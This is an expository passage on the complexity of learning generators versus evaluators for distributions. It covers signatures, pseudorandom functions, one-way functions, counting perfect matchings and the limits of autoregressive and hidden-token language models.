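Learning to sample can be hard even when sampling from a known distribution is easy. In a message authentication code, the sender and receiver share a secret key and use it to produce and check a short tag for each message. Anyone with the key can easily sample tagged messages. If the code is secure, a learner who sees only tagged messages can't produce new ones. De and colleagues use a variant of a code by Pietrzak to construct a class with this property. There is no public verifier, so a learner without the key doesn't have the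 evaluator from the signature example.

A construction that Kalavasis and colleagues found with the AI model GPT-6 Astra in 2026 keeps the public verifier. Each set in their class has a description consisting of a public key $p$ and a seed $s$, the random bits that key generation starts from. There are two cases:

- If $s$ generates $p$, the set contains the valid signed messages under $p$, each with a blank marker. Someone with the description can rerun key generation, recover the secret key and sign random messages.
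- If $s$ generates a different key, the set also contains every invalid pair, marked with $s$. Every combination of message and signature string now appears exactly once, so we can sample by choosing both at random and attaching the right marker.

Sampling from a known description is therefore always easy. But in the first case the samples reveal $p$ but not $s$, so a learner that could produce more of them could forge signatures. An evaluator is still easy to learn. Any sample with a marker reveals $s$, and if no sample has one, the set is almost certainly of the first kind. The verifier can then check membership, and the size of the set is known in both cases.

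Samples can also be more useful than the description. The symmetries of a graph are the ways of relabeling its points that leave the connections unchanged. Nobody knows an efficient way to sample them for every graph. But performing two symmetries in a row gives another symmetry, and enough random symmetries generate all the rest. De and colleagues use this kind of structure for a problem in which learning to sample is easy, but sampling from the description is as hard as a well-known graph problem. With secure signatures, by contrast, there is no efficient way to combine valid examples into new ones.

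### Is the example artificial?

The results for 3-CNF formulas and pairs of halfspaces only partly rebut the objection that these distributions are hard just because cryptographers designed them to be. Both classes are natural, but the hard cases in the proofs are signature verifiers encoded as members of those classes, and a typical formula from an application may be much easier.

Xiao points out that some classes like this suggest evaluators are harder to learn than generators, while others suggest the opposite. Xiao therefore also considers the class of everything that circuits of size $n^2$ can compute. This class can represent any distribution with a polynomial-size generator, because padding its strings with zeros makes the generator small relative to their length. If even one contrived subclass is hard to learn, so is the whole class. Therefore, if secure unique signatures exist, no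 efficient algorithm can learn a generator for every distribution that has a small one. Because the proof relies on an artificial example, it is little evidence about any particular source of data.

Xiao also proves that, for the full class of circuits, learning to generate is at least as hard as learning to classify. An efficient algorithm that learns generators for all these circuits would yield one that learns classifiers for them, provided some efficient process produces the examples to be classified.

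Real data include signatures, for instance in emails and software releases. A language model trained on signed emails might write messages that readers couldn't tell from the originals without checking the signatures. Each message would end with a block of characters that looks like a signature, but the verifier would reject practically all the new signatures. If every original email were signed, the model's total variation distance from the source would therefore be close to 1.

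## Pseudorandom functions: distributions that neither learner can copy

A learner can find an evaluator for signed messages because anyone can check a signature. If checking also required the secret key, the learner could find neither a generator nor an evaluator. Kearns and colleagues use pseudorandom functions to construct distributions of this kind. Each one has a small generator and a small evaluator, but no efficient learner can find either.

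### Functions that look random

A truly random function on 128-bit strings is a table with $2^{128}$ rows, each holding 128 independent coin flips, which is far too large to store. A pseudorandom function replaces the table with a short random key $k$ and an efficient procedure that computes $f_k(x)$ for any input $x$. An attacker may ask for the values at any inputs. The function is secure if no efficient attacker can distinguish the answers of $f_k$ from those of a truly random table noticeably better than by guessing.

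An equivalent definition uses an exam. The attacker requests as many values of $f_k$ as time allows, then names a new input $x$ and receives $f_k(x)$ and a random string, in random order. The attacker passes by identifying $f_k(x)$. A guess is right half the time, and for a pseudorandom function no efficient attacker can exceed that rate by an inverse polynomial in $n$.

Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali built such functions from any procedure that stretches a random seed into a string twice as long that still looks random. The function's key is the first seed. For each bit of $x$, we stretch the current seed and use the left half as the next seed if the bit is 0, or the right half if it is 1. A 128-bit input takes 128 steps, although the full tree of seeds has $2^{128}$ leaves. Suitable stretching procedures exist exactly when one-way functions do, so the same is true of pseudorandom functions.

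### Theorem 17

The distribution $D_k$ draws a random $n$-bit string $x$ and outputs the pair $(x, f_k(x))$. Anyone with the key $k$ can generate such pairs and can also compute the probability of any pair $(x, y)$, which is $2^{-n}$ if $y = f_k(x)$ and 0 otherwise.

A learner without the key could attach $n$ random bits to a random $x$, which gives a KL divergence of $n$ bits. Suppose some efficient learner could reduce this to $\ell$ bits. An attacker could use that learner to take the exam:

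1. Ask for $f_k$ at many random inputs and give the pairs to the learner. They are exactly samples from $D_k$.
2. Run the generator $H$ that the learner outputs, and obtain a pair $(x,y)$.
3. If $x$ is new, name it for the exam and choose $y$ if it is one of the two strings. In all other cases, guess.

This works if $H$ often produces a correct pair that the learner never saw. Kearns and colleagues show that, for at least a fraction $1/n$ of the inputs, $H$ must give the correct pair a probability of at least $2^{-(n+\ell+2)}$, or the divergence would exceed $\ell$. Adding up these probabilities and leaving out the few pairs that the learner saw, $H$ produces a new correct pair with probability at least $1/(5n2^\ell)$.

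We can get a better bound from the fact that an average of logarithms is never more than the logarithm of the average:

$$-\ell\;\le\;\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_x\log_2\!\big(2^nH[x,f_k(x)]\big)\;\le\;\log_2\sum_xH[x,f_k(x)]$$

The last sum is the probability that $H$ outputs a correct pair, so this probability is at least $2^{-\ell}$. Leaving out polynomially many inputs hardly changes the probability. For $n=128$ and $\ell=7$, the 1994 bound is 1 in 81,920 and this bound is 1 in 128. Without the learner, a guess at $f_k(x)$ has a 1 in $2^{128}$ chance of being right.

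The argument still works when the allowed error grows logarithmically with $n$. If $\ell=c\log_2 n$ for a constant $c$, the generator produces a new correct pair with probability about $n^{-c}$, which is enough to break the function. For 1,024-bit inputs and $c=2$, the allowed error is 20 bits, and about one generated pair in a million would be new and correct. So no efficient learner can reliably reduce the divergence from $n$ bits to any constant multiple of $\log n$. Ruling out an error of $\sqrt n$ bits would need a stronger assumption, because $2^{-\sqrt n}$ shrinks faster than any inverse polynomial.

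The 1994 paper only sketches this proof. Sweke and colleagues prove the result in full for total variation distance, showing that a generator within distance $1/n$ lets the attacker pass with probability at least $1/2+1/(7n)$.

As with signatures, better access doesn't help the learner, because the exam already lets an attacker ask for $f_k$ at any input. $D_k$ also has a small autoregressive model, which flips $n$ coins to choose $x$, then computes $f_k(x)$ and outputs it with certainty. So there are small next-token models that no efficient learner can copy, even with full access to their probabilities. Any general guarantee for copying language models therefore has to assume further structure, such as low rank.

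### Evaluators and weak pseudorandom functions

Theorem 17 also covers evaluators, which the sketch leaves out. Pirnay and colleagues give the missing argument. An attacker with an evaluator attaches each of the two exam strings to $x$ and chooses the pair with the higher probability.

Suppose the evaluator is within total variation distance 0.1 of $D_k$. It can give the correct pair less than a hundredth of its true probability for only about 10% of inputs, since otherwise the distance would exceed 0.1. It gives all the wrong pairs a total probability of at most 0.1, and each input has $2^n-1$ wrong answers, so a random wrong answer almost never gets even a hundredth of the correct pair's true probability. The attacker therefore passes about 90% of the time. Pirnay and colleagues use fixed thresholds instead and prove a pass rate of at least 5/8 for any distance below 1/9.

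This attacker never has to choose an input, because an evaluator works for whatever $x$ it receives. The proof therefore needs only a *weak* pseudorandom function, which is secure against attackers who see its values at random inputs and take the exam at a random input. The attacker can't use a generator to take that exam, because a generator produces its own $x$. Pirnay and colleagues list as an open question whether weak pseudorandom functions also make generators hard to learn.

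A simple example shows that they don't always, if we accept the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption. The example uses the squares modulo a large prime $p=2q+1$, where $q$ is also prime. The assumption is that, given $g$, $g^a$ and $g^b$ for secret random $a$ and $b$, no efficient algorithm can distinguish $g^{ab}$ from a random square. It implies that $f_k(x)=x^k$, with a secret exponent $k$, is a weak pseudorandom function on these squares.

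But a learner with one pair $(x,x^k)$ can raise both parts to the same random power $r$ and get a correct pair for $x^r$. Modulo 23 with $k=3$, the pair $(2,8)$ and $r=5$ give $(9,16)$, which is correct because $9^3$ leaves remainder 16. Unless $x$ is 1, $x^r$ is uniformly random, so the learner can build an exact generator from a single sample. An evaluator would break the Diffie–Hellman assumption. Unlike the learner for Hidden Coin, this one doesn't need a larger hypothesis to achieve a smaller error.

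The function isn't pseudorandom in the full sense, because an attacker who can choose inputs can ask for the values at $x$ and $x^2$ and see that one is the square of the other.

### What would happen without one-way functions

If one-way functions exist, no efficient learner can find generators or evaluators for the class of all distributions with small generators, since that class contains every $D_k$. To see whether the converse holds, suppose one-way functions don't exist.

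*Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (Chakraborty, Hulett and colleagues, 2026) describes two tools, each possible exactly when one-way functions don't exist. *Universal extrapolation*, from a 1990 paper by Impagliazzo and Levin, takes an efficient sampler and one of its outputs, and draws almost uniformly from all settings of the sampler's random bits that produce that output. *Universal approximation*, which Impagliazzo described in 1992, estimates the output's probability.

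These tools require knowing the sampler, which a learner does not. Naor and Rothblum, in *Learning to Impersonate*, consider two people, Alice and Bob, who share a random secret that lets Alice recognise Bob's messages. An eavesdropper, Eve, knows how they choose the secret and which algorithm Bob runs, but not the secret itself. She wants to produce the next message and have Alice accept it as Bob's.

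With unlimited computing time, Eve can always learn to imitate Bob after watching enough messages. If nearly all the secrets that fit the messages so far lead to the same prediction, she can imitate him without knowing which secret is right. If they lead to different predictions, she will learn something about the secret from the next message, and the secret contains only a limited amount of information. More precisely, Eve can average the predictions from all the secrets, weighting each secret by its probability given the messages so far. The expected KL divergence between Bob's distribution for the next message and her prediction equals the information that the message reveals about the secret. For a 256-bit secret, these divergences add up to at most 256 bits, so over 10,000 messages they average at most 0.026 bits.

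Naor and Rothblum prove that on the order of

$$\frac{\log|S|}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}$$

messages are enough, where $S$ is the set of possible secrets. The messages don't have to be independent, and Bob's behaviour can change over time. Eve has to decide as she goes when she has seen enough, because Bob could send a fixed message a million times before using the secret at all.

If one-way functions don't exist, universal extrapolation suggests how an efficient Eve could impersonate Bob. She draws a random secret and random bits for Bob that fit everything she has seen, then runs Bob's algorithm for one more step. Naor and Rothblum prove that an efficient Eve can learn to impersonate every efficient Bob if and only if one-way functions don't exist.

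### Success on average and success on every target

Eve's task is easier than the learner's task in the 1994 definition, because a known process draws the secret and she is allowed to fail on rare secrets. The 1994 learner must succeed on every distribution in the class, including any that no efficient process would find.

Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, compare five learning tasks, ordered so that a solution to any of them gives a solution to the next:

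- predicting the next block of any sequence that a short, efficient random program produces;
- learning a generator for every distribution with a short, efficient sampler;
- classifying examples almost as well as the best small circuit, even if the labels are noisy;
- learning every rule that a small circuit computes, with the right to ask for labels;
- predicting the labels of a randomly drawn rule slightly better than by guessing.

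A predictor is easy to turn into a generator. If we treat independent samples as a sequence, the next block is a fresh sample, so a generator can store the samples and run the predictor on them. Predicting one bit at a time also gives an evaluator, because we can estimate each next-bit probability by repeating the prediction.

If one-way functions exist, all five tasks are impossible. If instead typical instances of every problem in NP (the problems whose solutions are quick to check) are easy, all five are possible. There may also be no one-way functions even though some NP problems are hard on typical instances. Goldberg and colleagues leave open exactly how the five tasks relate to the standard statements about cryptography and complexity.

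One obstacle is that a learner for every target would also break *auxiliary-input* one-way functions. Such a function takes an extra string and has to be hard to invert only for some choices of that string, and there may be no efficient way to find those choices. Nobody has shown that if ordinary one-way functions don't exist, auxiliary-input ones don't exist either.

The general results for the two tasks are therefore:

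| Situation | Learning a generator | Learning an evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| One-way functions exist | Impossible for the class of all small generators, even with an error of $O(\log n)$ bits (Kearns and colleagues) | Impossible for the same class, and weak pseudorandom functions are enough to prove it (Pirnay and colleagues) |
| One-way functions don't exist, and a known efficient process draws the target | Possible for nearly all targets (Naor and Rothblum) | Possible for nearly all targets, by estimating next-bit probabilities |
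| One-way functions don't exist, and the learner must succeed on every target | Open, but possible if NP is easy on typical instances (Goldberg and colleagues) | Open, but possible under the same condition |

If we only ask for success on average, each task is feasible for the class of all efficient samplers exactly when one-way functions don't exist. In narrower classes, one task can be easier than the other. The generator is easier to learn for Hidden Coin and for pairs $(x,x^k)$, and the evaluator is easier to learn for signed messages. These classes don't contradict the general result, because each leaves out the distributions that would make its easy task hard.

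### From generators to classifiers

The step from generators to classifiers in the list above is Xiao's theorem from the section on signatures. To see why it holds, suppose an algorithm learns generators for all small circuits. We can run it on examples labeled by an unknown rule and get a circuit that produces new labeled examples. This circuit generates each example together with its label, so it isn't yet a classifier, which has to label any example it is given.

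To label a given $x$, we need random bits that make the learned circuit output $x$. We can find them by using the learner again. By the argument of Theorem 17, it could break every pseudorandom function, even one hidden in a specially chosen circuit, so it also gives us a way to invert circuits, including the one we just learned.

The theorem fails for some particular classes. One is the quadratic-residue example in the Hidden Coin section. Xiao's other example uses a pseudorandom permutation, a keyed scrambling of $n$-bit strings that looks random. Predicting one bit of the scrambled string from the original is hard. But a learner that sees only some scrambled bits, and never the original, sees independent fair coins, because scrambling a random string gives another random string. The same bit may appear in several places, so the learner only has to find which places always agree to produce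 an exact generator and an exact evaluator.

Xiao's theorem also assumes that an efficient process produces the examples. Xiao constructs a hypothetical oracle, a black box that every algorithm may consult. With this oracle, generators are easy to learn, but some classification problems remain hard because no efficient process can sample their examples. Most standard proofs in complexity theory still work when every algorithm has the same oracle, so removing the assumption would require a different kind of proof.

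### What a quantum learner could do

Sweke and colleagues use the tree construction to build distributions whose generators a quantum computer can learn but, under the Diffie–Hellman assumption, an ordinary computer can't. Each step of the construction raises one of two public numbers to the power of the current seed, modulo a large prime. Every sample includes the public numbers, so only the key is secret.

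A small example uses the prime 23 and the public numbers 2 (for input bit 0) and 8 (for input bit 1). If a result is above 11, we subtract it from 23 so that it can serve as the next seed. With key 3 and input 01, the first step gives $2^3=8$. The second step gives $8^8$, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 23, so the sample is the input 01 with the output 4.

A quantum computer can work backwards because it can efficiently find discrete logarithms, which are the exponents that produce given powers. In the example, 4 is the eighth power of 8, so the previous seed was 8. Since 8 is the third power of 2, the key is 3. One sample is enough to find the key, which gives an exact generator. Pirnay and colleagues point out that the key also gives an exact evaluator, so the same distributions separate quantum from ordinary learners for both tasks.

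The learner sees the function's values only at random inputs and needs to find the key, so it wouldn't have been enough for a quantum attacker to be able to distinguish the pseudorandom function from a random one.

Someone who knows the key can check the learned generator by running it and the true generator on the same random bits. The total variation distance between their distributions is at most the fraction of runs in which their outputs differ. A checker who sees only samples from the learned generator needs at least on the order of $2^{n/2}$ of them, or about $2\times10^{19}$ for $n=128$.

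These separations require a large, error-corrected quantum computer. The distributions are artificial, and Pirnay and colleagues say they almost certainly don't appear in nature.

### The assumptions in December 2026

The examples so far rely on five unproven hardness assumptions, about factoring, quadratic residuosity, RSA, Diffie–Hellman and noisy parity. Proving any one of them would show that one-way functions exist, and therefore that P is not equal to NP, which is still an open question.

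Nobody has published an efficient algorithm for an ordinary computer that refutes any of the five assumptions. A large quantum computer would break all of them except, it seems, noisy parity. They also differ in strength. Fast factoring would break quadratic residuosity and RSA, and fast discrete logarithms would break Diffie–Hellman, but other attacks could also break any of these three.

Much of the public-key cryptography now in use depends on factoring or discrete logarithms. In August 2024 the US standards agency NIST published three standards, FIPS 203, 204 and 205, meant to resist quantum computers. Two rely on structured lattices and the third on hash functions, so none depends on any of the five assumptions here.

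A fast factoring algorithm would make an evaluator for Hidden Coin easy to learn and would let forgers break RSA signatures, so both would stop being examples of a separation. A fast algorithm for discrete logarithms would also remove the pairs $(x,x^k)$ as an example and would end the quantum advantage for the tree distributions. Theorem 17 requires only that some one-way function exists, so it would still hold if any one of the five assumptions is true.

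## Perfect matchings and next-token prediction: when sampling gives probabilities

In the previous examples, an efficient generator could exist without an efficient evaluator, or the reverse. Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani proved in *Random generation of combinatorial structures from a uniform distribution* (1986) that this can't happen for a large family of counting problems, called *self-reducible* problems. We can build solutions to these problems piece by piece, with each partial choice leaving a smaller problem of the same kind. For such a problem, there is an efficient algorithm for sampling solutions almost uniformly if and only if there is an efficient algorithm for approximating the number of solutions. Each solution has probability one over that number under the uniform distribution, so approximating the number also approximates the probabilities.

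The formula "$x_1$ or $x_2$" has three solutions, 01, 10 and 11. Suppose we have a sampler that returns random solutions of any formula we give it, and we want to count the solutions of this one. About two thirds of the samples have $x_1=1$. We then set $x_1$ to 1 and give the sampler what is left of the formula, which is true whatever $x_2$ is. Half of the new samples have $x_2=1$. So the probability of 11 is

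$$\frac23\cdot\frac12=\frac13$$

and the count is 3. The solution 01 would have given the same answer, since $x_1=0$ has probability 1/3 and $x_2$ must then be 1.

In the other direction, we can use counts to sample solutions. Two solutions start with 1 and one starts with 0, so we set $x_1=1$ with probability 2/3. After a 1, there is one solution for each value of $x_2$, so we choose $x_2$ with a fair coin flip. After a 0, the only choice is $x_2=1$. Each of the three solutions then appears with probability 1/3.

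### Counting matchings with a sampler

*Relationship between Counting and Sampling* (Vigoda, 2006) works through the general argument for matchings. A matching in a graph is a set of lines in which no two share a point. A graph with 100 lines can have $2^{50}$ or more matchings, which is too many for us to estimate the probability of one by waiting for it to appear in samples.

Instead, we remove the lines one at a time until only the empty matching remains. Before each removal, we sample matchings of the current graph and record what fraction don't use the line we'll remove next. This fraction estimates the number of matchings after the removal divided by the number before. The true ratio is at least 1/2, because deleting the line from the matchings that use it gives distinct matchings that don't. The product of the true ratios is one over the number of matchings in the original graph.

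For example, a path through four points $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ has three lines and five matchings: the empty one, each line alone, and $ab$ together with $cd$. Removing $cd$ leaves three matchings, then removing $bc$ leaves two, and then removing $ab$ leaves one. The ratios are 3/5, 2/3 and 1/2, and their product is 1/5.

Errors build up over the ratios. If each of 100 estimates is 1% too high, the product is too high by a factor of $1.01^{100}\approx2.7$. To guarantee an error below 10% in the worst case, each ratio would have to be accurate to about 0.1%. Random errors partly cancel, though, and 100 independent errors of about 1% typically combine to about 10%. This reduces the total number of samples from the order of $m^3$ to the order of $m^2$ for a graph with $m$ lines. Jerrum (2003), in *Counting, Sampling and Integrating*, shows that

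$$\frac{75\,m^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

samples are enough for a relative error of at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least 3/4. That is 75 million samples for 100 lines and 10% error. Repeating the whole procedure and taking the median makes failure as unlikely as we want.

A systematic error in the sampler doesn't cancel in this way. Vigoda therefore requires samples within total variation distance $\varepsilon/(12m)$ of uniform, which is 1 in 12,000 in this example. This adds little running time, because an efficient almost-uniform sampler is defined as one whose running time grows only with the logarithm of the inverse error.

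Such a sampler exists for matchings. Jerrum describes a random process that starts from any matching and repeatedly changes it. Each step does nothing with probability 1/2. Otherwise it picks a random line and deletes it if it is in the matching. If the line is not in the matching, the step adds it as long as the result is still a matching. In the long run every matching is equally likely, and a polynomial number of steps is enough to get close to this.

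### Building a sampler from counts

To sample matchings using exact counts, we decide whether to include each line, one at a time. In the path example, two of the five matchings use $cd$, so we include it with probability 2/5. If we include it, we delete $c$ and $d$ with all their lines. Otherwise, we delete only the line $cd$. We then repeat the step on the smaller graph.

With approximate counts, each choice has slightly wrong odds, and over many choices some matchings become noticeably more likely than others. Vigoda corrects this with a method taken from Sinclair. Since the sampler makes its choices one at a time, multiplying their probabilities gives the exact probability $p(M)$ with which it produced the matching $M$. We then keep $M$ with probability proportional to $1/p(M)$ and otherwise start again, so matchings that are more likely to be produced are also more likely to be discarded.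 If the counts are accurate to within about $1/n^3$ for a graph with $n$ points, most attempts succeed.

This makes the sampler much more accurate than the counts it uses. If the counting algorithm is deterministic, all matchings that survive the correction are exactly equally likely. If it is randomised, the only remaining error comes from the small chance that one of its estimates is bad.

### Perfect matchings

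A matching is perfect if it covers every point. Deciding whether a graph has a perfect matching takes polynomial time, but Valiant proved that counting perfect matchings is #P-complete, meaning that it is #P-hard and in #P. This is true even for bipartite graphs, whose points fall into two groups with lines only between the groups. Planar graphs, which we can draw without crossing lines, are an exception, because Kasteleyn's method computes the exact number from a determinant.

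Perfect matchings are self-reducible too. We pick a point and use samples to find its most common partner. With $n$ points, this pair occurs in at least $1/(n-1)$ of the perfect matchings, so its frequency is easy to estimate. We then match the pair, delete both points and repeat on the smaller graph. After $n/2$ steps, the product of the estimated frequencies is approximately one over the number of perfect matchings.

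The difficulty was finding a sampler. Early random processes also passed through near-perfect matchings, which leave two points uncovered. In some graphs these outnumber the perfect ones by an exponential factor, so the processes almost never reach a perfect matching. Jerrum, Sinclair and Vigoda solved this for bipartite graphs in 2004 by weighting near-perfect matchings according to which two points they leave uncovered. For general graphs, Štefankovič, Vigoda and Wilmes showed in *On Counting Perfect Matchings in General Graphs* (2017) that no choice of such weights makes the same process work.

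OpenAI found an efficient algorithm for general graphs in September 2026, and *A simplified proof of the FPRAS for counting perfect matchings* (Liu and Meng, 2026) gives a shorter proof. The algorithm starts with a complete graph, in which every two points have a line between them. With 20 points, this graph has $19\cdot17\cdots3\cdot1=654{,}729{,}075$ perfect matchings. Each line has a weight, initially 1, and the weight of a matching is the product of the weights of its lines. The algorithm gradually lowers the weights of the lines that aren't in the given graph. At each stage, it samples matchings in proportion to their weights and uses them to estimate the ratio by which the total weight changes. Multiplying the known starting number by these ratios gives an estimate of the number of perfect matchings in the given graph.

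Suppose we want to count the perfect matchings of a square without its diagonals. The complete graph on the same four points has three perfect matchings, one of which consists of both diagonals. If each side has weight 1 and each diagonal has weight $w$, the total weight of the matchings is $2+w^2$. This total falls from 3 at $w=1$ to 2.01 at $w=0.1$, close to the correct count of 2.

The sampler in this algorithm keeps two matchings. One kind of step replaces two lines of the first matching with two other lines on the same four points. The other kind swaps the matchings along an entire cycle whose lines alternate between them. Liu and Meng simplified the proof that a process based on these steps mixes fast enough. So near-uniform sampling and approximate counting are now possible in polynomial time for every graph, although exact counting is #P-complete.

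### Estimating the probability of a text

A text has the same piece-by-piece structure: once we fix its beginning, we still have to choose a continuation. The text's probability is the product of its next-token probabilities, by the chain rule, so anyone who can sample continuations of any chosen beginning can estimate each factor from frequencies. We draw many next tokens after the text's first token and record how often its second token appears, then do the same after the first two tokens, and so on.

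For a token of probability $p$, the frequency in $N$ draws has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. To make this a fraction $\delta$ of $p$, we need about

$$N=\frac{1-p}{p\,\delta^2}$$

draws. With $\delta=0.1$, this is 100 draws for a token of probability 1/2 and 9,900 for one of probability 0.01. For a token of probability $10^{-6}$ it is $10^8$, which takes more than a day at a thousand draws a second. If a token never appears, we learn only that its probability is probably below about $3/N$, and it might be 0.

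If a text has 1,000 tokens, each with probability 1/4 given the tokens before it, then estimating the probability of the whole text to within about 10% takes some 300,000 draws at each position, or 300 million in total. Waiting for the complete text to appear would take about $10^{602}$ draws, because its probability is about $10^{-602}$.

Counting solutions takes fewer samples than estimating the probability of a particular text, because we can choose which solution to follow. In a formula, we can always fix the next variable to its more common value among the remaining solutions, so every ratio we estimate is at least 1/2. With a particular text, we have to estimate the probability of every token it contains, including the rare ones.

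Khurana and Tomer (2024), in *Founding Quantum Cryptography on Quantum Advantage*, analyse the method for strings of $n$ bits. They use the term "post-selected sampler" for a procedure that draws continuations of a given beginning. The method gives a good estimate if neither the string nor any of its beginnings is much less probable than it would be under fair coin flips. It can fail on other strings, but those rarely turn up when we draw the string from the distribution. For instance, the strings with probability below $2^{-n}/1000$ have a total probability below 1/1000, because there are only $2^n$ strings.

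An imperfect sampler can be close to the target in total variation distance and still be badly wrong after an unlikely beginning of a string. But Khurana and Tomer show that the estimates remain accurate for most strings drawn from the target if the sampler's error is small enough.

They use this result to build cryptography. If the probabilities of a quantum device's typical outputs are hard to approximate, then completing its outputs from a given beginning must also be hard. This gives a one-way puzzle, where the beginning of an output is the puzzle and the rest is the solution. A quantum computer can generate the two together, but it can't efficiently find a solution when given only the puzzle.

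The estimated probabilities can also make a quantum sampler repeatable. A quantum sampler's randomness comes from measurement, so running it twice usually gives two different strings. Khurana and Tomer estimate the probability that the next bit is 0 and choose the bit by comparing this estimate with a random number supplied from outside. The same random numbers then almost always produce the same string, though the string can change if one of them falls very close to an estimated probability. The sampler then behaves like a generator in the 1994 sense, but it still needs a quantum computer.

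### Whole samples and chosen beginnings

This is consistent with the separations in the earlier sections, where the learners received complete samples from an unknown distribution and couldn't choose how a sample began. If they could choose, a learner for noisy parity could find the secret almost at once. A learner for pseudorandom functions could estimate the probability of a string while it had that access, but still couldn't build an evaluator to use afterwards.

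The OR circuits show that we may be unable to sample continuations of a chosen beginning even when we have a generator. Take a circuit whose gates each read two hidden bits. The probability that all gates output 1 is the product of each gate's probability of outputting 1 given that all earlier gates did. Each of these conditional probabilities is at least 3/4, because ones at some gates only make ones at the others more likely. We could therefore estimate them efficiently if we could sample each gate's output under that condition. But by Sly's theorem, their product is intractable to approximate for some of these circuits, so drawing the conditional samples must be intractable for some of them too. For example, rerunning the circuit until the first 100 gates all output 1 may take far too long.

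Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani's equivalence avoids this because the sampler has to work on every smaller problem as well as the original. A sampler for a single graph isn't enough to count that graph's matchings by this method.

Perfect matchings are also an example where whole samples are enough. De and colleagues use them to illustrate their learning problem, in which the learner sees random perfect matchings of an unknown graph and must produce more. The learner can collect every line that appears in any sample and treat the result as the graph. Every perfect matching of this reconstructed graph is also a perfect matching of the original. A graph with 100 points has at most 4,950 lines, so if each missing line occurs in fewer than about 2 in a million of the original's perfect matchings, the reconstruction loses at most 1% of them. About 6.5 million samples achieve this with 99% probability.

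The learner can then run the 2026 algorithm on the reconstructed graph to sample and to approximate probabilities. In the section on signatures, the learner could also closely reconstruct the 3-CNF formulas from samples, but it had no efficient way to sample from the result.

### Strings that are hard to write from left to right

The factoring example in the first section, a product of two primes followed by the primes, is easy to generate and to evaluate but hard to write from left to right. Any one-way permutation, a one-way function $f$ that rearranges the $n$-bit strings, gives another example. Each sample is a pair $(f(x),x)$, with $x$ chosen uniformly at random. A generator can pick $x$ first and then compute $f(x)$, and an evaluator returns $2^{-n}$ for $(y,x)$ if $f(x)=y$ and 0 otherwise. But a next-token model has to write $f(x)$ first and then invert $f$ to find $x$.

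Powers modulo a prime give a small example. Modulo 11, the powers $2^1,\dots,2^{10}$ leave each of the remainders 1 to 10 exactly once. Since $2^6=64$ leaves remainder 9, one of the strings is "9, 6". To predict what follows the 9, the model must find the exponent 6, which is a discrete logarithm. For a large, well-chosen prime, nobody knows an efficient way to do this on an ordinary computer.

Allowing the model to be approximate doesn't help much. By the averaging argument from the section on pseudorandom functions, a next-bit model with a KL divergence of $\ell$ bits would invert $f$ on a random input with probability at least $2^{-\ell}$, so even a model with a divergence of 10 bits would break $f$.

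Writing the string in the opposite order removes the difficulty, because $x$ comes first and $f(x)$ is then easy to compute. But some distributions are hard to write from either end, such as the sequence $f(a),a,b,f(b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are independent random strings.

In *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) construct a distribution that no compact autoregressive model can represent. A model is compact if its parameter count and running time grow at most polynomially with the length of the text. Each string in the distribution is a logical formula followed by one of its solutions. A valid string of length $L$ has weight $(1/3)^{L+1}$, and its probability is this weight divided by the total weight of all valid strings.

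The next symbol after a formula can reveal whether the formula has any solutions. Given a formula $\varphi$, we can add a new first variable $x_0$ and form

$$(x_0\text{ and }\varphi)\ \text{ or }\ (\text{not }x_0\text{, and all other variables are }0)$$

This formula always has at least one solution. If $\varphi$ has $k$ solutions, the new formula has $k+1$, of which $k$ start with $x_0=1$, so the next symbol is 1 with probability $k/(k+1)$. This probability is 0 if $\varphi$ has no solution and at least 1/2 otherwise. Twenty draws of the next symbol would distinguish the two cases with an error probability below one in a million.

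A compact autoregressive model of this distribution would therefore give small circuits for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Researchers think such circuits are very unlikely to exist. If they don't exist, no choice of parameters gives a compact model of this distribution, however much data or computing time goes into the search. Under the same assumption, Lin and colleagues show that a compact autoregressive model can't give positive probability to exactly the valid strings. If it gives positive probability to all of them, it must give some invalid string at least as much probability as some valid one.

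However, typical strings in this distribution are easy to sample. We can write 0, write 1 or stop, each with probability 1/3, and start again whenever the result isn't a formula followed by a solution. This takes a constant number of attempts on average. The procedure also shows that long strings are very rare, so a table of short strings would account for nearly all the probability. Lin and colleagues' result is about representing every string correctly. In contrast, $(f(x),x)$ is hard for typical strings, but showing this requires the stronger assumption that one-way permutations exist. Lin and colleagues say they don't know whether most sets of strings with an efficient membership test cause the same difficulty.

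### What hidden tokens change

Lin and colleagues compare autoregressive models with three other families, each of which lacks an advantage that autoregressive models have. An energy-based model computes a score for a whole string, but there is generally no efficient way to sample from it or to find the constant that makes the scores add up to 1. A lookup model can store any distribution on strings of limited length, but its table may grow exponentially with that length. A model with hidden variables can still generate strings efficiently, but computing the probability of a visible string may require a sum over exponentially many hidden ones.

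Hidden tokens add no power if a model writes them after the visible text, because the visible tokens are already fixed by then. If the hidden tokens come first, they can make it easy to sample from a distribution whose probabilities are hard to compute. For example, a model can choose a hidden solution and then write a visible formula that this solution satisfies. Deciding whether a given formula has positive probability then requires deciding whether it has a solution.

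Language models that reason before answering also write hidden tokens before visible ones. Sampling still gives probabilities for short answers. If a model answers "yes" with probability 0.3 after hidden reasoning, about 230 complete runs on the same question are enough to estimate that probability to within 10%, without summing over chains of reasoning.

For longer answers, supplying the visible beginning and sampling the rest may give the wrong probability. Suppose a model flips a hidden coin and writes the result twice, so it answers 00 or 11 with probability 1/2 each. We estimate the probability that the first bit is 0 as 1/2. To estimate the probability that the second bit is 0 given that the first is 0, we supply the question and a first 0 and let the model continue. But the model flips a new hidden coin and writes that result, so the second bit is 0 only half the time. Multiplying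 the two estimates gives 1/4 for the probability of 00 instead of 1/2.

A correct conditional sample needs a hidden coin that agrees with the visible 0. We can get one by running the model from the question and keeping only the runs in which it writes 0 itself. This takes two runs on average here, but it would take a million for a visible beginning of probability $10^{-6}$. Frequency estimates for long texts are therefore practical only if there are no hidden tokens, or if we can continue from the chosen beginning with hidden tokens drawn to match it. Some commercial services let customers choose the beginning of an answer, and others don't.

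## Neural generative models: which can report a probability

Neural networks that generate images, sound or text also define distributions. All of them can draw samples, but only some can compute the probability of a given output.

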